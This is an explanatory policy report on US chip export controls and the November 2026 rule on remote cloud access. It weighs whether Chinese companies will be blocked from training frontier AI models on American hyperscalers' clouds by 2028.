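# Will US export and cloud rules stop Chinese companies from training frontier AI on American clouds by 2028?

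## The question and the background it needs

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has revised the restrictions several times, but for four years they dealt almost entirely with chips that Chinese companies would buy or hold. Chinese companies could still rent such chips over the internet, and several of the largest did. On 19 November 2026 BIS closed part of this gap with a rule on renting chips in data centers outside the United States, but the rule did not cover data centers inside the country.

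Forecasters disagree about whether US export and cloud rules will shut Chinese companies out of training the most advanced AI models on American clouds by 2028. These clouds belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centers worldwide. The American hyperscalers include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The answer depends largely on what "shut out" and even "2028" mean, so it helps to define both before weighing the forecasts.

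### Training on rented chips

Training a large AI model means adjusting many billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. The adjustments happen in small steps, each requiring a huge amount of arithmetic. One chip would need many lifetimes to finish a large run, so developers spread every step across thousands of chips, which have to pool their results before the next step can start. If the links between the chips are slow, the chips sit idle. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that training is easiest with all the chips in one location. He also estimates that the computing power used for a frontier run, meaning one of the largest of its time, has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

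Few developers own that many chips, and they do not have to, because they can rent them. A cloud company buys the chips, installs and links them in a building with power and cooling, and sells time on them by the hour or under contracts that run for years. The customer's engineers can sit in Beijing, upload their program and data over the internet, start the run and watch its progress. At the end they download the finished model, a set of files containing its parameters, and keep it after the lease ends. The chips stay in the building throughout, so training a frontier model does not require the developer to have them on hand. Some other uses do require the chip on hand, such as autonomous weapons, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment.

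Chinese companies have openly rented chips abroad. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia, and Tencent, which signed a $1.2 billion contract to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips from a Japanese cloud company. Both arrangements were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026. Tan says 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model (to adapt an existing one with some extra training) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

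### Where the chips sit

A Chinese company that wants to rent can look in three places:

- an American company's data center in the United States
- an American company's data center abroad, such as a hyperscaler's site in Malaysia
- a foreign company's data center abroad, such as the Japanese provider's that Tencent uses

The question concerns American companies' data centers, both in the United States and abroad. Foreign companies' data centers matter because Chinese developers could use them instead. If Microsoft turns a Chinese developer away and the developer trains the same model with a Japanese provider, the block on American clouds has held, but Washington has gained little. Conversely, Tan warns that restricting only the data centers abroad would encourage Chinese firms to consider renting inside the United States, where no comparable restriction applies.

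It is hard to say how much of this renting already happens on American clouds. Tan sorts the market by country, not by who owns the cloud, and finds solid evidence of Chinese companies renting in third countries but very little information about renting in the United States. Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer to stay off American soil because Washington can collect intelligence there more easily. This is a plausible guess, but the evidence could also be thin because nobody has looked hard. Tan also doesn't name an American hyperscaler as the provider in any of the foreign cases.

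### What would count as an effective block

In this report, an effective block means that no PRC-headquartered company trains at frontier scale on chips rented from an American hyperscaler.

A company counts as PRC-headquartered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts. So does a company based in Hong Kong, which US export controls treat as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

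Frontier scale is the computing power that the largest training runs use at a given time, so the threshold rises every year. The rules fail this test if a Chinese company does even one full frontier training run on an American cloud. Renting a few hundred chips to fine-tune or run an existing model doesn't count. Because the test is strict, someone who expects the rules to stop most such training could still reasonably answer no.

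If the US licenses a Chinese company to train frontier AI on an American cloud, the rules count as not having stopped it. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS reviews license applications case by case, and it could approve such training, perhaps as part of a trade deal. The rules would then have worked as written, but the company would still be training at frontier scale on American chips, which is the issue here.

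"By 2028" could mean before 1 January 2028 or by the end of that year. Those deadlines are about thirteen and twenty-five months from early December 2026. In either case, the rules must be blocking such training at the deadline, so a run that finishes in early 2027 would not settle the question. The later deadline gives the US government another year to extend its rules to data centers in the United States or to give them up in negotiations. If McGuire's growth rate holds, the threshold for frontier scale would also be about four times as high at the later deadline as at the earlier one.

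The test still has two problems. It measures the outcome and not the cause, so it could come out positive because Chinese companies chose to train elsewhere, either for the reason Tan gives or because they had enough chips of their own. Also, a company that trained under a shell company's name would break the block even if nobody found out, so it is much easier to show from public evidence that a block has failed than that it has held.

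### Exports, reexports, transfers and licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods and technology with military uses. They apply to three kinds of transaction, each defined in the regulations. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, as when a dealer ships a rack of chips from California to Malaysia. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when the buyer sends the rack on to Indonesia. A transfer (in-country) is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, as when the Indonesian owner hands the rack to another firm in Indonesia.

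Under these definitions, moving a rack from California to a data center in Virginia is not an export, because the rack stays in the United States. A change of user in Virginia is not an in-country transfer either, because such a transfer can only take place within a *foreign* country. The EAR do cover some dealings inside the United States, such as showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, which counts as a "deemed export". Renting out computing time does not count as one, because it hands over neither.

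BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that the November 2026 rule narrows the old position without overturning it. The rule does so by controlling the shipment or transfer of chips that a data center abroad will use to rent out computing capacity. This makes it an end-use control, which depends on what an item is for as well as where it goes.

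A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. A license requirement is not a ban, and its effect depends on how BIS reviews applications. Most applicants can expect approval under a presumption of approval and denial under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review leaves the decision to officials' judgment. BIS can tighten or loosen its controls considerably by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

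### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To decide which chips need a license, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the control list entry for advanced chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

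MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI training consists mostly of this step. Manufacturers count it as two operations in their datasheets, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. For a chip with several processing units, one adds up the figures for all the units.

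Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second with 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion operations in datasheet terms. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the TPP is the same. The chip table in MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) lists the same figure, 15.8k, for the H200, a close relative of the H100 with faster memory.

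The main control threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can fall under the same control if its performance is high enough for its area. TPP can also be added across chips to measure a whole data center. The November 2026 rule applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

TPP measures peak arithmetic, which chips rarely reach in real training. By TPP, Huawei's Ascend 910C is about three-quarters as good as Nvidia's H200 (12,032 against 15,840), according to the news explainer *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. But researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whom McGuire cites, found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, accounts for some of these gaps, and the Bureau of Industry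 and Security has begun to consider it. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) as well as on TPP (21,000).

### How the rules developed

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China.
- 17 November 2023: The headquarters test takes effect, covering Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
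- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opens sales of the H200 and similar chips to China to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issues guidance confirming that the headquarters test still applies.
- 19 November 2026: The rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

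Later rules rely on the headquarters test more than on any other part of this history. The 2022 controls depended mainly on a chip's destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a license requirement based on where the recipient is headquartered, even if the recipient is located elsewhere. The test covers any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the Export Administration Regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The November 2026 rule uses the same wording for customers who rent chips.

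The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this license requirement to another part of the EAR, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed with it. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that BIS confirmed at the end of May that the requirement predated the rule and remained in force. BIS also said that "bona fide" data center operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide".

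Unlike most of the list, the January 2026 policy loosened controls. Until then, applications to ship these chips to China had faced a presumption of denial, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the change. The new policy limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. According to the Federal Register text, it also requires the recipient to run know-your-customer checks (steps to establish who a customer is) to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Remote access thus entered the rules about ten months before it had a separate rule, but only as a condition on chips bound for China itself.

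The November 2026 rule is much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. (Recent US government documents use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI.) The interim rule is already in force, but it is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise it.

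## Three forecasts and the people who make them

People who argue about the cloud rules fall roughly into three groups. Hawks believe Washington can keep Chinese developers off American chips, including rented ones, and want it to do so soon. Skeptics expect the developers to get around any rules Washington writes. Doves want Chinese companies to keep renting the chips, preferably from American providers, and expect Washington to let them. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 Rhodium Group research note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, uses the terms "hawks" and "doves", but the skeptics have no settled name.

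Most of these people are arguing for a policy, and a forecast about 2028 is at best implied in their reasons.

### The hawks: a block can hold

The hawks' case rests on China's shortage of good chips. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called this shortage "the central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI. FDD was responding to the argument that Chinese chipmakers are catching up so fast that Washington might as well sell American chips to China. If FDD is right, Chinese developers who lose access to American chips can't get as many Chinese chips of similar quality. Some data centers in other countries might prefer Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, but Tan notes that Chinese suppliers currently have very few to export.

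Several hawks add that the advantage is temporary. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a former senior director for technology on the National Security Council, argued for export controls in June in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, citing "a historic opportunity" (Feith, 2026). Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has a more specific reason to hurry, which is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many other hawks think that models able to do this without human help may be months away, and that the United States has a limited window in which to use its lead in computing power. They also think the process may be dangerous enough to justify speed limits on frontier development. They want the tightest possible controls because they think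 the United States could safely slow down only if China did too.

Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, so its argument should be read with care but not dismissed. The bigger limitation is that Anthropic addresses how valuable a block would be and leaves open whether one would hold. The block would not have to last indefinitely, though, since one that held only through the decisive months would achieve most of what Anthropic wants.

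Congress has hawks in both parties. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, complained on 3 December about "remote access workarounds" and about Chinese developers who use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If advanced chips are going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed both the Trump administration and Nvidia but agreed that American AI technology must not help China's military.

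Mike Lawler, the House Republican who sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. The act would count remote access as an export, which would let BIS regulate cloud rentals inside the United States as well as abroad, with civil and criminal penalties for companies that break its rules. The House has passed it. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version.

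There are also practical reasons to think renting is easier to stop than smuggling. A smuggled chip that has reached Shenzhen is out of Washington's reach, whereas a rented chip stays in a building that the cloud company controls, and the company can cut off the customer at any time. A frontier run takes weeks or months, so officials who discover the customer halfway through can still stop it. (The customer may by then have downloaded a saved copy of the half-trained model, and could try to finish it elsewhere.)

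The size of a frontier run also makes it harder to hide. Tan's estimate suggests that the 2,300 chips INF Tech rented are at least a hundred times too few for one. A run would then need at least 230,000 chips, which would draw about 230 megawatts before cooling, at roughly a kilowatt each. To rent that many, a customer has to negotiate a large contract, and the provider may have to build the site first. Tan points out that a developer could hide the total by spreading the work over several data centers. But that would slow the training, and the developer would have to keep up the disguise at every site.

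The hyperscalers have a lot to lose. Tan puts their investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, and those sites depend on American chips that BIS can hold back. Nvidia is an example of how scrutiny can change a company's habits. Investigators are looking into one of its customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, over the suspected diversion of chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive has since told senators, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the company has a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. But a hyperscaler can legally rent chips in Virginia to a Chinese developer, so fear of penalties doesn't keep it from doing so.

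### The skeptics: a block will leak or miss its target

Skeptics start with this lawful route. Konstantin Pilz, who founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, co-wrote a December 2026 report on how China gets computing power. In the Fortune article *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, Rogelberg (2026) cites the center's estimate that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips runs through data centers in the United States. "It's still the best thing they can get their hands on," Pilz told Rogelberg. He explained that a Chinese company would want to rent there because the chips China can import legally are weaker and smuggling is illegal and uncertain, while an American data center offers predictable access to the best hardware.

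Pilz also expects smuggling networks to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. They have often sent chips to China through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but the November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips bound for those countries. Pilz's prediction is the most specific in the debate, and court cases and trade data over the next two years should show whether it is right. If it is, BIS will find the next round of controls harder, because Japan, Taiwan and European countries are close US partners with a large legitimate demand for chips.

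Mishel Kondi, an analyst at C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has studied how smugglers and buyers adapted to the earlier rules. In *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), she used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. The routes include purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and a chip importer with $4.6 billion of business, whose ownership Kondi mapped. She concludes that China has shown "a sustained and adaptive ability" to get the chips by exploiting gaps between jurisdictions.

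This is good evidence that the chip controls leak, but a block on American clouds could hold even while the smuggling continued. The two parts of the skeptics' case should therefore be judged separately. They argue that smuggling and foreign rentals defeat the block's purpose, and also that the open route on American soil means there is no block.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that the chip controls are meant to stop. Developers who can't buy chips will rent them, and if they can't rent them in one place, they will try another.

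Some skeptics think the deeper problem is the companies' incentives. Since 2023, any company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to complete a formal registration with the government. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats this registration as a condition of survival. It concludes that American enforcement can't reach the incentives Beijing has created and that tighter controls strengthen them. The registration requirement alone doesn't explain why a developer would risk breaking American law. But the Chinese government can close these companies' home market to them, so they answer to it first.

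Export controls rely on companies to turn away customers they have strong incentives to serve. Jessica Liao, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), compares the Chinese market to Tolkien's One Ring because Nvidia's chief executive, once in it, found it nearly impossible to give up. Cloud companies face the same temptation. Tan reports that Chinese customers have already reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years.

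The skeptics' argument that evasion moves faster than regulation is stronger for smuggling than for renting. A smuggler can send the next shipment through Osaka, but a developer who loses access to 200,000 linked chips in Malaysia can't find another 200,000 in Portugal the following month, because somebody has to build the site and connect the power first. That delay could be long enough to matter by 2028. It would not apply to renting in the United States, where much of the world's capacity already exists and no rule prevents it.

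### The doves: let them rent, and from American companies

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended letting Chinese companies rent chips remotely when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked whether a Chinese company that used Nvidia chips in Singapore remotely would end up with meaningfully different AI from one that had the chips itself. Huang replied that there was "largely no difference", according to IANS's *Huang tells Senate there is 'largely no difference'* (2026), a news agency report. He said remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and had never been a loophole, and that the policy "had wisdom in it". When Britt asked about the downside of changing it, Huang answered "decoupling", meaning a split between the Chinese and American technology industries.

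Huang's written statement gives two principles behind this: the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. Renting fits both quite well, since the provider keeps the chips and can serve Americans first.

The doves argue mainly that access to American hardware keeps Chinese developers dependent on it. Engineers who train models on Nvidia chips write their software for those chips, and moving it to another make takes time and money. Every year that Chinese developers spend on American hardware makes the move more expensive, and it deprives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers of customers who would help them improve. Cutting the developers off would force them to switch. Rhodium Group attributes this reasoning to Huang and other doves, who also play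 down recursive self-improvement as a normal step in AI development and so see less need to hurry. Tan finds a similar idea in the second Trump administration's export policy, which aims to make China and other buyers dependent on American technology.

Hawks have several replies. One is that Beijing has seen the trap. Tan reports that it has required Chinese technology companies to use more homegrown chips, reacted coolly to the offer of Nvidia's H200 and considered import restrictions of its own. Another is that renting undermines the leverage Washington gets from chip sales, because a China that can rent the best chips has less need to buy the second-best. Hawks also expect Chinese companies to use the time on American hardware to catch up with their American competitors. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, adds that American chips and clouds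 give finished Chinese models a platform on which to spread. (That concerns running models for customers, which is a different matter from training them.)

The reply about Beijing seems the strongest. Chinese companies depend on American chips today, as their billion-dollar contracts to rent them show. But that dependence will last only as long as Beijing tolerates it, and Beijing is working to end it whatever Washington does. Letting Chinese companies rent might slow that effort but is unlikely to stop it.

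The doves also expect the US government to learn about Chinese AI development from Chinese cloud customers. Tan sets out this argument without endorsing it. Cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means to. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. American agencies might therefore be able to follow a Chinese developer's progress through its cloud provider, which they could not do if the developer trained on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question.

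One objection is that if Chinese companies avoid American sites because of surveillance, as Tan suspects, the ones most worth watching are the least likely to come. The argument is stronger once Washington has restricted renting elsewhere, because a developer who can no longer rent in Malaysia or Japan may accept being watched in Virginia. This makes the November 2026 rule, which doesn't cover American sites, less of a defeat for the doves than it first appears. Rhodium Group has worked through a scenario of this kind, in which President Trump funnels Chinese renting through American hyperscalers as part of a deal with Beijing.

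The doves' last argument is that Washington should save a cutoff for when it is needed more. Washington could cut off Chinese renters quickly if their AI became more threatening, but it "can pull this lever only once", as Tan puts it. If it acts early, it gives up the threat for a small gain, and China may retaliate. In 2025, after the United States extended its export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, Beijing imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths. China also makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. Tan was writing in May. In November Washington imposed part of such a cutoff, and China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

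Hawks also make this argument about leverage. Tan reports their view that the authority to restrict renting would be a useful threat even if BIS never used it. They have a point, because a threat to cut off renters only works if the government has the legal power to carry it out. Tan writes that BIS has limited tools for data centers inside the United States. Doves who want Washington to be able to cut off Chinese customers there therefore have good reason to support the hawks' bill.

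Tan suggests that Washington may have left renting unrestricted as a deliberate strategy, and Huang told the senators much the same. This is plausible for data centers abroad, since BIS could have attached conditions to chip exports years ago, but for data centers in the US, the lack of legal authority explains the inaction just as well.

Other parts of Huang's testimony were less helpful to the doves. His answer that renting and owning are much the same is the hawks' main premise, and a good reason to restrict both if one restricts either. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes Huang admitting that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator McCormick asked whether Nvidia had a system to be confident that Chinese users of clouds in Singapore or Malaysia were not on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organizations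 that need a license to receive American goods. "We don't have a system that enables that to happen," Huang said. He told Senator Andy Kim that it was "nearly impossible" for a chip company to know users several layers down the supply chain. These answers strongly support the skeptics, although a cloud company is much closer to its customers than a chipmaker is. Huang even called the November 2026 rule "a step in the right direction" and said more would be needed.

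### What each group wants and what it expects

Many of the hawks' statements are pessimistic about the current rules, even though hawks often sound the most confident. Scott's demand to slam the door implies that it is still open, and Lawler's bill would be unnecessary if existing law reached American data centers. Hawks forecast that a block can hold if Congress and the administration build a complete one. The doves' forecast comes true only if Washington comes to share their goals. The skeptics' forecast is compatible with almost any policy preference, since one can support every control on the list and still expect Chinese developers to get around them.

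| Group | Wants | Expects by 2028 | What would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | No Chinese access to advanced American chips, bought or rented | A block holds if it covers American soil and officials enforce it | Congress closes the gap, and a Chinese company still completes a frontier run on a hyperscaler's chips |
| Skeptics | No common policy | Chinese developers keep training on American chips, through lawful gaps or new countries | Large rentals end, and no comparable capacity turns up elsewhere |
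| Doves | Renting from American providers, with the option to cut customers off | Washington permits it | Washington bars renting on American soil and keeps the bar in place |

The forecasts can also come true together. Hyperscalers might turn away every Chinese developer while smuggled chips and foreign clouds supply the same computing power. The hawks would then be right that the rules can keep Chinese developers off American clouds, and the skeptics would be right that this doesn't reduce the computing power those developers can get. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely be unable to commit fully to either tight controls or a deal.

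### The facts in dispute

The groups differ over values, such as how much risk is worth taking for revenue. They also differ over facts, and evidence can narrow these disagreements:

1. How much renting abroad the November 2026 rule stops. Hawks need it to reach the large sites, and skeptics expect it to leave gaps.
2. Whether any existing law keeps Chinese companies from renting inside the United States, and how much they rent there.
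3. Whether a cloud company can tell who is renting and what for. The hawks' point about size suggests that it can, at least for the largest customers.
4. Whether certificates, audits and location checks add anything that a determined customer can't fake. Huang told senators that Nvidia now imposes a tool for verifying the identity and location of its chips, but that not all customers will accept it.
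5. How many chips reach Chinese developers through smuggling and foreign data centers, and how fast these routes move when Washington closes one.
6. Whether that computing power is enough to train a frontier model, or only to fine-tune and run existing ones.
7. Whether the embargo on chipmaking equipment has held China back or has hastened its self-reliance, as doves fear cloud controls would.
8. Whether Washington will keep its rules and enforce them when Beijing retaliates or offers a deal.

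## What the November 2026 rule requires of data centers abroad

The November 2026 rule contains two license requirements that affect Chinese companies renting chips abroad. The first covers advanced chips for any data center abroad that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in the PRC. The second covers advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, but exempts American companies. An American hyperscaler can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a license but still need one before renting many of them to a Chinese company.

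A new section of the EAR, § 744.24, contains the requirement that depends on the customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the rule, prohibits anyone from exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips without a license if they know the chips will go into such a data center. In practice, this control on hardware limits what the data center can sell.

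### The chips and servers it covers

BIS gives each kind of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. According to Morrison Foerster, § 744.24 applies to ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. It also applies to related entries ending in ".z", which cover products that are as powerful as the chips in 3A090 or the computers in 4A090 but that BIS classifies by another feature, often encryption. Many AI servers encrypt data, so a control without the .z entries would not cover them. The section excludes only one part of 3A090, high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and stores data for it.

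The EAR still apply to chips made or assembled abroad, because the foreign direct product rule extends them to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. Most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, and a server can travel from there to Malaysia without entering the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

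American chips also stay under the control when a foreign manufacturer builds them into a larger system. A foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25 percent. This *de minimis* rule doesn't apply under § 744.24.

### Who needs a license

The license requirement applies only if the company shipping or transferring the chips has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, of how the data center will use them. Under the EAR, a company has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that the chips will be used that way, and BIS can infer this awareness if the company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Suppose a server maker sells 5,000 B200s to a new Malaysian firm whose only announced customer is in Shenzhen. The server maker can't protect itself by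 not asking what the chips are for. But if it asks reasonable questions and receives convincing lies, it probably doesn't have knowledge, and the sale is lawful for the server maker.

BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes finding out whether anyone in China or another covered country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies.

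Which company needs the license depends on when the data center gets its Chinese customer. If the data center already has that customer when it orders the chips, the seller needs a license before exporting or reexporting them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that if the Chinese customer comes after the chips are delivered, the data center's owner, its operator or any "other party making the transfer" must get a license. The license is required even if no chip moves, because the EAR treat a change of end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. Without this provision, a data center could order its chips for European customers and switch to Chinese customers a month after delivery. Morrison Foerster adds that the duty applies even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. A company that buys used servers from a bankrupt data center has the same duty as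 the first buyer.

One company may own the building while an investment fund owns the servers and a cloud company sells time on them. All three might qualify as an owner, an operator or a party to the transfer, and each might expect another to apply. Hyperscalers have this problem less often because they usually own the servers they rent out.

Whoever applies, BIS will review the application case by case.

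### The headquarters test

Section 744.24 uses the headquarters test from the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule. That test was meant for chip purchases, and it kept a company in Shanghai from avoiding the controls by having a subsidiary in Singapore take delivery.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that this requirement had outlasted the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that BIS's promise not to enforce the license requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the EAR covered only chips for companies not headquartered in the PRC. Exporters still needed a license for chips going to PRC-headquartered companies unless a license exception applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to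 D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) give the same interpretation.

The guidance did not cover renting. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a license to receive one H100 but not to rent thousands from a nearby data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That description is fair on this point, because § 744.24 applies the 2023 test to the renter.

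The new section also covers "direct or indirect" access, and computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. The word "indirect" seems to cover resellers. If a hyperscaler rents 2,000 chips to a Malaysian reseller and knows the reseller will rent them to a company in Beijing, the hyperscaler needs a license. The word "for" seems to cover contractors, such as a Singapore firm that trains a model for a Chinese company and sends it the finished files. In both cases the hyperscaler needs a license only if it knows about the arrangement, and a reseller or contractor may have good reason not to tell it.

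### The threshold in chips

A data center falls under § 744.24 only if it provides a "significant" volume of computing power, which means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. At that rate, about 330 B200s reach the threshold, and they would fit in 42 servers of eight chips each.

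This is a low threshold compared with the deals that worried Washington:

| Rental | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 330 B200s | 12 million | 1 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia, 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent in Japan, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| A frontier run on 230,000 B200s | 8.3 billion | 690 |

The figure for INF Tech assumes its chips perform like B200s, and the last row uses the rough minimum for a frontier run that follows from Tan's estimate. A company training at frontier scale therefore can't stay below the threshold by trimming its order. It would have to spread the run over about 700 data centers that BIS did not count together, and the slow links between them would probably make the run impractical.

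TPP measures the speed of the chips, regardless of how long the customer keeps them. On the natural reading, a Chinese company could rent 300 B200s for two years without a license, but renting 400 for a week would require one. The rule also applies whatever the chips are used for, with one exception for recommender systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models, so the rule covers using a finished model to answer users' questions. It also covers weather simulation, even though BIS justifies the control by the risk that advanced AI will help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

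Controls on remote access remain much looser than those on physical shipments, although the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the rule would narrow the gap. A PRC-headquartered company still needs a license to take delivery of a single H100 abroad, but it can rent 700 of them without one. For small and medium-sized jobs, such as fine-tuning, renting is still easier.

The gap will narrow if BIS leaves the threshold where it is. Each new generation of chips has a higher TPP, so it will take fewer chips to reach 12,000,000. Ordinary business customers will also need more computing power, so more of them will exceed the threshold. BIS may then come under pressure to raise the threshold, and could raise it a hundredfold and still cover a frontier training run.

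### Counting across sites and customers

Operators can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the 12,000,000 threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers". Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough.

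Hyperscalers normally work this way. They copy customers' data to a second building so that it survives if the first loses power, and they move work between the two. A hyperscaler that rents 200 B200s to a Chinese company in Malaysia and another 200 in Indonesia may therefore cross the threshold, though neither site would alone. It is less clear whether a hyperscaler's entire worldwide network counts as one set of linked data centers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves PRC-headquartered customers from the rest.

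The definition also makes it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it among several sites. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so the developer must connect the sites. Sites operated by one company are probably linked for that reason alone. A developer who rents from several unrelated companies has a better chance of hiding the run, because each company may not know that the developer is also renting from the others.

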